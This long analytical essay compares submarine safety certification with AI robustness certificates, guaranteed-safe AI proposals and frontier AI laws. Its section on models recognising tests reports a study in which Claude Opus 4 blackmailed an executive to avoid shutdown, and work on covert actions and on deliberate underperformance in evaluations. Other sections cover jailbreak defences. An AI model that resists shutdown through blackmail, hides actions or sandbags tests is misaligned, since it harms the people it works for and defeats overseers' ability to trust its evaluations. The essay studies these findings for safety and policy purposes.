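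Seawolf- and Virginia-class boats have computerised steering, known as fly-by-wire ship control. The usual inspections of parts could not show that its software would work correctly, so the Navy set up a separate certification for the software and the electronics that run it. According to NAVSEA, this certification covers the original design and every later change. It is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the control system will not cause an accident or prevent the boat from recovering from flooding or jammed control surfaces.

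Like SUBSAFE, the programme does not cover the crew's choice of course. Connecticut's steering came under both because it is a Seawolf-class boat, but the Navy blamed the grounding on the crew's navigation.

A third programme covers small research submersibles and the chambers through which divers leave a submarine. It applies to operating procedures as well as equipment, and NASA quotes its aim as preventing any "material or procedural failure" that would endanger the people inside. So NAVSEA will certify procedures, at least where there are few of them and the people who follow them are the ones at risk.

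### How the boundary has moved

SUBSAFE's boundary has changed over time. The reasons Sullivan gave for redrawing it included better recovery from flooding and more disciplined identification and tracking of material. The near-loss of USS Dolphin led to another change. Sullivan defined the programme's purpose only in terms of flooding, while NAVSEA's 2019 manual also mentions recovery from control surface casualties, though this may be a difference of wording.

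All these changes concern the boat and its equipment. When the Navy has wanted SUBSAFE's rigour for something else, it has usually created a separate programme, as it did for fly-by-wire. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, who had punished San Francisco's captain in 2005, later became head of the Navy and ordered a cybersecurity programme modelled on SUBSAFE. Certification for navigation would probably also have had its own programme.

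### The reforms after 2021

After Connecticut's grounding, the Navy set out to improve its existing training and certification instead of creating a separate program for navigation and command. In November 2021 the two admirals in charge of the submarine force ordered a navigation stand-down. Breaking Defense quoted one of them, Houston, as saying that the force had "very rigorous navigation safety procedures" and that the boat's leaders had fallen short of them. Military Times' *Navy holds navigation stand down for submarine force after undersea collision* (2021) reported that submarines kept operating while crews reviewed the lessons of the accident and the procedures for planning and managing risk.

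Of the investigation's 28 corrective actions, 13 were still in progress in April 2022 and one was "enduring", with no end date. U.S. Pacific Fleet blacked out many of them, but the legible ones address much more than the crew's own mistakes. The review of crew training and certification was to produce clear guidance on balancing missions against safety. The submarine force was also adding a psychological and leadership assessment to how it chooses captains, along with reviews by people who had worked with the candidates. Engineers had checked the fathometers on the other Seawolf-class boats and found no problem common to the class.

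On 9 September 2021, about three weeks before the grounding, the Pacific submarine force had already told Connecticut's squadron to stop sending its Seawolf-class boats away from home for pre-deployment training, because the pace was hurting morale.

By November 2022 the Navy had completed 27 of the 28 actions, and Houston expected the last by the spring of 2023, according to Military Times. He had revised the training of officers at every level and added navigation training for junior sailors. Future captains would practise using their equipment to avoid undersea obstacles, whereas earlier courses had mostly warned them about the obstacles.

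Houston also said that Connecticut's crew had not done what procedure required, "so we're giving them additional procedures". Teaching sailors the reasons behind the rules, which he also promised, seems more likely to help, since the crew ignored the procedures it already had.

The most promising change was to have new software search a chart for every shallow spot in about three seconds, a job that sailors had done by eye. The software would almost certainly have found the charted depths that Connecticut's planners overlooked, and so given the captain a reason to put more people on navigation. It could not have found the seamount, which was not on the chart.

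None of the actions the Navy left readable gives an office outside the operating chain of command a veto over a crew's deployment. Pacific Fleet ordered the submarine force to send the results of its certification review to two fleet commanders, so outsiders cannot tell what the review changed. A count of completed actions shows only that people did the work.

Accidents since then are also weak evidence of how well submarine crews now navigate. In November 2024, for example, USS Virginia snagged the net of a small fishing boat off northern Norway, and nobody was hurt.

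Even five years without another seamount strike since Connecticut's grounding would be weak evidence that the reforms had worked. If they had achieved nothing, and submarines still hit seamounts at the same rate as between 2001 and 2021, the chance of such a record would be about 60 per cent. By the rule of three, the Navy would need more than 30 years without a strike before the record alone could show that the risk had fallen.

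## Robustness certificates for neural networks

The Navy can certify a weld more strictly than a watch team, partly because engineers can write down in advance what a sound weld is. Guaranteeing how an AI system will behave is difficult partly because good behavior, like a watch team's, is hard to specify in advance. People can prove a few narrow properties of a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The proof most like a hull certificate guarantees that an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, will give the same answer after any change to the picture below a stated size.

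Image classifiers need robustness guarantees because an attacker can usually change a network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences that seemed to work, but others broke many of them with stronger attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee that holds regardless of the attack method.

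### How randomized smoothing works

In the guarantee, the size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 of them by 8/255 each.

Smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier, f. Given a picture x, a computer makes many copies and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. It runs f on each noisy copy, and the most common answer becomes the answer of a new "smoothed" classifier, g. Because the noise is far larger than the changes the certificate covers, an attacker's small change shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly and can change only a limited share of f's answers.

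Cohen and colleagues worked out how large the change can be before the vote might flip:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, and g gives the same answer for every change to the input smaller than R. p_A is the probability that f puts a noisy copy of the input in the leading category, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90 per cent of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

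Suppose σ is 0.5, the leading category gets 90 per cent of the votes and the runner-up gets 10 per cent. Then

R = (0.5/2)(1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker could change one pixel value by about 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each, without changing g's answer. If the leading category got 99 per cent of the votes and the runner-up 1 per cent, the radius would be about 1.16.

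The proof is easiest to follow with two categories. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, out of all those that give 90 per cent of the votes to the leading category at x, would lose votes fastest as the picture changed. It is one whose boundary between categories is flat and at right angles to the change. After a change of size d, it still gives the leading category a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

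where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves 75 per cent of the votes, and a change of 0.64 leaves a tie. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without anyone examining the inside of f. SUBSAFE works the other way, since the Navy trusts a hull because inspectors have checked its parts.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. In the experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading category and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A. They set p_B to 1 − p_A. The method abstained if the vote was too close, and its chance of certifying a false radius was at most 0.1 per cent.

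Even if all 100,000 votes agree, we can conclude only that p_A is probably above 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ. By the same arithmetic, the Navy's record of no sinkings only puts a probable upper limit on the chance of a sinking.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Noise σ | Pictures classified correctly | Classified correctly and certified at that radius |
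|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Other researchers soon improved the radii by training on deliberately altered pictures.

### What the certificate leaves open

A robust answer can be wrong. A classifier that called every picture a cat would be perfectly robust because its answer would never change. The last column of the table counts only correct answers because the testers already knew what each picture showed. A person using the classifier on a new picture would get a radius but would not know whether the answer was right.

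The certificate also covers only small changes in pixel values. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f than its votes. Rotating a picture by a few degrees alters nearly every pixel value, so the change usually far exceeds the radius, though a person would still recognise the picture at once. Brightening can exceed it too. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values, and raising each by one step out of 255 gives a change of size 1.5, more than twice the radius in the example. The classifier would probably still label the brighter picture correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

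The certificate also does not cover the system around the classifier. In a car, the camera may be dirty, or the braking software may react too late to a correct classification. Similarly, a hull certificate covers only certain loads, and it relies on the crew's navigation to keep the boat within them.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that a certificate can be misleading as well as incomplete. Ghiasi and colleagues altered images by more than the certified size while keeping the changes hard to notice, and got wrong answers with large certified radii. For example, a smoothed classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as a hook. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the altered images had larger average radii than the originals at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5). The effect was weaker on ImageNet, where the average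 radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and smaller for the altered images at the other two.

Each of those certificates correctly guaranteed that similar pictures would get the same label. The danger is that a person or another program might mistake a large radius for evidence that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the picture.

### What researchers have certified for language models

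A language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. Its output has no single label to hold constant, and a user can phrase the same request in countless ways. The certificates published in 2025 and 2026 therefore cover narrower properties, such as staying on one subject.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, considered a chatbot that should answer only health questions. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable general model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The general model proposes a reply, and the guide model calculates how probable that reply is without seeing the user's prompt. If the general model finds the reply much more probable than the guide does, the system rejects it and tries again, up to a set number of times.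 Then it refuses to answer. For any reply y to any prompt x,

probability of y given x ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where G(y) is the probability the guide gives to the reply, N is its length in tokens, T is the number of tries and k sets how strict the test is. The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt that anyone could write. This is much broader than a radius around one picture.

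Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. The bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 per cent of the off-topic texts. Tighter bounds made the system less useful. On a medical test, the general model scored 73.4 per cent alone, 66.7 per cent with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 per cent with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. They estimate that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹, so it would presumably score closer to 47.7 per cent.

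That estimate is also generous, because each bound applies to only one particular reply. The chance of getting any off-topic reply is the sum of the chances of each one, and nobody can list them all, so Emde and colleagues used a sample.

They also give the example of a tax chatbot that might still answer "once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that is a good answer to a question about tax returns. They describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it with its users' aims. A medical chatbot could give dangerous advice about medicines and stay within its certificate.

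Other certificates concern jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The SmoothLLM defence makes copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's replies. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak fails completely once a certain number of characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), that rarely holds in practice, because jailbreaks lose their effect gradually. The paper proposes a weaker assumption that is more likely to be true, namely that a jailbreak fails with at least a given probability.

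*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that randomly removes parts of the user's text and combines the results. Its certificate covers any attack that alters only a limited number of pieces of the prompt. In tests on Llama-3, the defence cut one type of attack's success rate from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, but the certificate does not guarantee that drop. Rewriting the whole request changes too much for the certificate to apply, much as rotating a picture does for image classifiers' certificates.

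Long conversations weaken such guarantees. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.99, the simplest lower bound for 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes an attempt to tighten this bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the margin of safety changes. In tests, six models did better than their certified bounds, as expected if the bounds are valid.

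*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a model is to break a rule that a program can check when it replies to a fixed prompt. The software follows the most probable beginnings of a reply and adds up the probabilities of the complete replies that obey or break the rule. If the replies that obey it total 0.60, those that break it total 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 is unchecked, the probability that the model obeys the rule is between 0.60 and 0.75. The paper classed a prompt as risky if the upper end of this range was below 0.9.

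The researchers applied the method to five models with openly available weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The bounds for a single prompt involve no statistical uncertainty. To judge a model over many prompts, they drew 300 at random for each task from a larger set, each with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour, and used the results to calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, a lower limit on the share of risky prompts in the whole set. For every model, at least 42 per cent of the privacy prompts were risky, meaning that the model had more than a 10 per cent chance of giving out an email address from a leaked collection. At least 27 per cent of the prompts in a test of insecure code were risky. For toxic language, the lower limit ranged from 14 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the model.

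Most of these results certify danger rather than safety. For toxic language, two of the five models received safe verdicts on 142 and 74 of 300 prompts, while the other three received at most one each. Replies were limited to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible replies grows rapidly with length. If the program that checks the rule misses a kind of insecure code, the certificate misses it too.

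### Guaranteed safe AI

All these certificates concern a model's inputs and outputs, but whether a reply hurts somebody depends on what happens next. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending the proof to cover the reply's consequences.

The approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. For a self-driving car, the world model would include roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would include rules of the road and a smaller set of core rules for a backup system. While the car drove, monitors would check that conditions still matched the world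 model, and the backup would take over if they did not.

In these terms, randomized smoothing has a specification (the answer stays the same) and a verifier (the sampling and the theorem), but no world model.

The argument for the proposal is that testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI had experts test ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory brought the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. They want developers of dangerous systems to prove safety to a similar standard, with a figure for the risk that society has agreed to accept, which SUBSAFE does not use.

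Critics reply that a proof covers only what has been specified and modelled. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody should expect strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He points out that engineers had proved the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal has "just moved" the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather study the threats directly.

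A commenter on Dickson's essay (in the thread under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*) argues that an engineer can prove a program will do its job even under attack, but that proving it will not harm something else is far harder, because the engineer has to know every way the rest of the world could go wrong. For example, a program might trigger an unknown fault in a distant server through a series of ordinary requests. Similarly, the emergency blow on Greeneville did its job but killed people aboard the Ehime Maru.

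*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the proposal's co-authors, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that a model can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Similarly, a system could guard against viruses without simulating a whole human body, by rejecting any genetic sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

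The essay also argues that engineers can prove that a system will always stay in a state from which a simple backup can recover, without having to define safety in full. It adds that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, but that here they are written down where others can check them.

I find this convincing for systems that people understand well. San Francisco's chart was a kind of world model. A proof that the route avoided every hazard on the chart would have been valid, and the boat would still have hit the seamount. A more cautious model would have treated thinly surveyed water as possibly shallow, which is roughly what Smith's suggested overlay would have done. But people can only make a model cautious in this way where they know it is weak. Where they don't know, a monitor can help, provided the system acts on its warnings. Connecticut's watch carried on even though the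 fathometer readings differed from the chart.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue less convincingly that accurate world models must be possible if AI can become dangerous, because an AI able to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well. However, its predictions may be encoded in a network that nobody can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both highly accurate and easy to understand.

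*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also narrows the proposal. It calls the approach a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It considers electrical grids and supply chains a better fit. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, told commenters on Dickson's essay that his focus was protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI.

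Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he expected. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, but he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

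In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, his successor, Ammann, moved £18 million into tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct. She expects machines to do more of the proving, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions that the proofs rest on. In a 2026 funding call, ARIA asked for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them.

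## Frontier AI safety laws and company frameworks

In 2025 and 2026 California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the European Union published a code of practice for the companies that make them. All four require companies to plan for certain dangers and report certain accidents, so their scope is limited, as SUBSAFE's is. None requires a mathematical guarantee, which researchers have not yet produced for a whole chatbot.

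### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, addresses what legislators called catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A harm must meet two conditions to count. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

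- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a chatbot helped a man plan a shooting that killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough, but the case would probably fall outside the definition because a gun is not on the list of weapons and the man would have fired it himself.

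Suicides fall outside the legal definition of a catastrophe however many there are, because each is a separate incident. If a chatbot with 500 million users contributed to one death a year for every 5 million users, it would contribute to 100 deaths a year, twice the threshold of 50, and none would count.

Companies must report some incidents much smaller than a catastrophe, including the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model, if either hurts even one person. SB 53 does not define loss of control. A lawyer might argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that encourages suicide against the developer's instructions, but I think that reading is strained, since the legislators' findings list loss of control next to hacking and biological attacks.

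Legislators changed what the law covers while drafting it. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff. Late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause harm, according to another Assembly analysis, so companies do not have to report many near misses.

New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law also sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and will require an annual independent audit from 2028.

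### The European code

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that signing is voluntary and that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

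The code's safety chapter does not specify a number of deaths. Signatories must always assess four dangers, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

Each company then decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, adds a safety margin and explains its reasoning. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

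The reporting rules cover much smaller harms than the American laws do. A company has 10 days to report a death if it has good reason to suspect that its model led to it, even indirectly, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

### OpenAI's own framework

Most large developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. The company may have changed some details since, because SB 53 requires a yearly review.

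OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Those thresholds are far higher than the ones in California's SB 53, so OpenAI has to address the smaller catastrophes covered by that law outside its own framework. In the same revision of its framework, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks and said it would handle it through its rules for the model's behaviour and for users. Eighteen months later, eight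 states accused ChatGPT of conduct that was mostly closer to persuasion than to weapons.

### What a company has to show

| | Published plan | Incident report | Audit | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days | None | Company chooses its tests and publishes summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, in more detail | Within 72 hours | None | As in California |
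| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | As in California |
| EU code | Goes to regulators; summary published if needed | Within 2 to 15 days | Company reviews its own compliance; outside security reviews | Required before release |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes | Not its purpose | Internal review | Tests for the three tracked abilities |

None of these requires anyone independent to certify that a model has a particular safety property. Under the American laws, the company writes its own plan and must follow it. The analysis of SB 53's earlier draft said the bill set no particular standards for the plans. A company can therefore comply by following a modest plan, and promising more gives it more ways to break the law. New York requires slightly more, since companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

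The penalties are small for companies of this size. A violation costs at most $1 million in California, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California can enforce its law only through media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois partly answers this objection with an audit, which the law firm Cooley describes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

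Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company and must have access to unredacted documents. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results.

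That signature is the closest thing to a certificate in any of the three state laws, and it certifies the company's conduct. SUBSAFE auditors also check conduct, but against requirements that an independent authority wrote. NAVSEA can also keep a boat from diving, whereas an Illinois auditor who finds serious violations cannot stop a release, though the attorney general can sue.

The EU code comes closer to certifying the model itself. Signatories must run state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, and send regulators at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's safety case, it must reassess the risks before releasing the new version. This resembles the Navy's re-entry control, which applies when a shipyard disturbs a certified part. The code also favours companies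 in which the executive who monitors risk does not run product development.

Such tests can support a claim that, for example, a model cannot give a beginner useful help with a pathogen. But testers' failure to get that help does not prove that nobody else could, so the code requires a margin for tests that did not bring out all the model's abilities. The company also makes the final judgement. The code mentions quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, like the certificates for narrow chatbots, only as one example of a safeguard a company might use.

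### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model is only useful if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a simulated office job in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

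The difference is large, but the researchers did not control what the model concluded in each run. Whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

Better evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025). OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research trained two models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising tests more often. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a panel of experts, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

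USS Connecticut's crew also did better when inspectors were aboard, and in both cases an examiner who sees only the test will be too confident. The two cases do differ in a few ways.

Unlike a crew, a model does not get tired or complacent, and companies can release the same version they tested. It may behave well in tests because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, without anything like an intent to deceive.

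A crew can perform better than usual during an inspection, whereas an AI model that detects a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately underperform. The EU code's definition of deception includes this behaviour. Under SB 53, a company does not have to report a model that deceives it during a test designed to provoke deception, but it may have to report one that does so in ordinary use.

Examiners can also test a model in ways the Navy could not test a crew. They can run the same test thousands of times, rewrite it to look like ordinary use, or search the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test. Checking ordinary behaviour is the remedy that carries over best. The EU code requires companies to monitor models after release, which serves the same purpose as reading Connecticut's fathometer log.

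### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona's suit adds that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

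According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions and helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. The suits are too recent for a court to have tested these allegations.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for teenagers, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is a poor guide to the few who use it for hours, who are probably most at risk.

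In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a test of difficult self-harm conversations, the company judged that an updated model responded as intended 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. Real conversations are usually easier than those in the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably well below 9 per cent. But even one bad reply for every 1,000 of those users would have meant 1,200 bad replies a week.

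OpenAI ran that test by choice. The table sorts the alleged harms, and some others, by whether the frontier rules cover them.

| Harm | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen made with a model's expert help kills more than 50 people | Inside | Inside |
| Hackers use a model for most of the work in a spying campaign | Probably outside: people direct it and the damage is too small | Inside as a cyber risk; a serious breach is reportable |
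| A user kills himself after a chatbot encourages him | Outside | Death reportable |
| A chatbot reinforces a user's delusions | Outside | Reportable if the harm is serious |
| Bad medical advice injures a user | Outside | Reportable if the harm is serious |
| A chatbot helps a person plan a mass shooting | Probably outside, whatever the death toll | Deaths reportable |
| A chatbot discourages a teenager from confiding in his parents | Outside | Possibly harmful manipulation |

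Anthropic reported the spying campaign in November 2025, saying that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The suits also touch on hacking, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That accusation is the closest to what the American frontier laws cover, but it would fall under them only if an attack were catastrophic in size.

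### Other laws that may apply

The attorneys general sued under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to deceive customers, so they did not need a frontier law. SB 53 also forbids false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. All three state frontier laws leave duties under other laws in place, so OpenAI could not defeat such a suit just by showing that it had complied with the frontier laws.

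Consumer protection suits can also cost companies far more than penalties under California's SB 53. Levy reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on its platforms. The settlement covered many claims, but it is 18,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

Families can sue AI companies themselves. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, claiming product liability and negligence.

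Some newer state laws deal with chatbots directly. Two weeks after SB 53, California's governor signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy that year. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion or a therapist under these laws is debatable. In Europe, the AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Regulators began enforcing the bans in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

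### Why the laws concentrate on catastrophe

California's legislators wrote that they wanted "targeted interventions" that balanced AI's benefits against its risks without burdening smaller companies. They found that the major developers already published frameworks but did not all report consistently, so they made publication mandatory. They also acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The case for targeted interventions resembles the case for SUBSAFE's narrow scope, since rules covering a short list of dangers are easier to enforce.

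OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without the model, and either sudden or irreversible. Suicide is irreversible, and OpenAI considers it measurable enough to test for, but a single death does not meet the company's definition of severe.

I think the best argument for separate rules on catastrophes is that lawsuits come too late to deal with them. A company can compensate a family, and the fear of having to gives it a reason to be careful. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the rules have to work before one happens.

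Critics answer that rules should also prevent the kinds of harm that are already happening. In 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that attention to hypothetical future dangers distracts from the harm that companies' automated systems already do. The eight suits lend that argument some support, because each alleged death is below the scale of harm that the frontier laws cover, and a court can act only after somebody has been hurt.

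A wider law would also have drawbacks. Regulators would have to define a good reply to a delusional user, which is harder than listing weapons, and a company might put its best safety staff on whichever harm produced the most lawsuits. But the EU code already requires companies to report single deaths as well as plan for catastrophes, so a law can cover both. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will check whether OpenAI followed its plan for biological weapons, but the act won't require the auditor to check the protections the company says it has built for teenagers.
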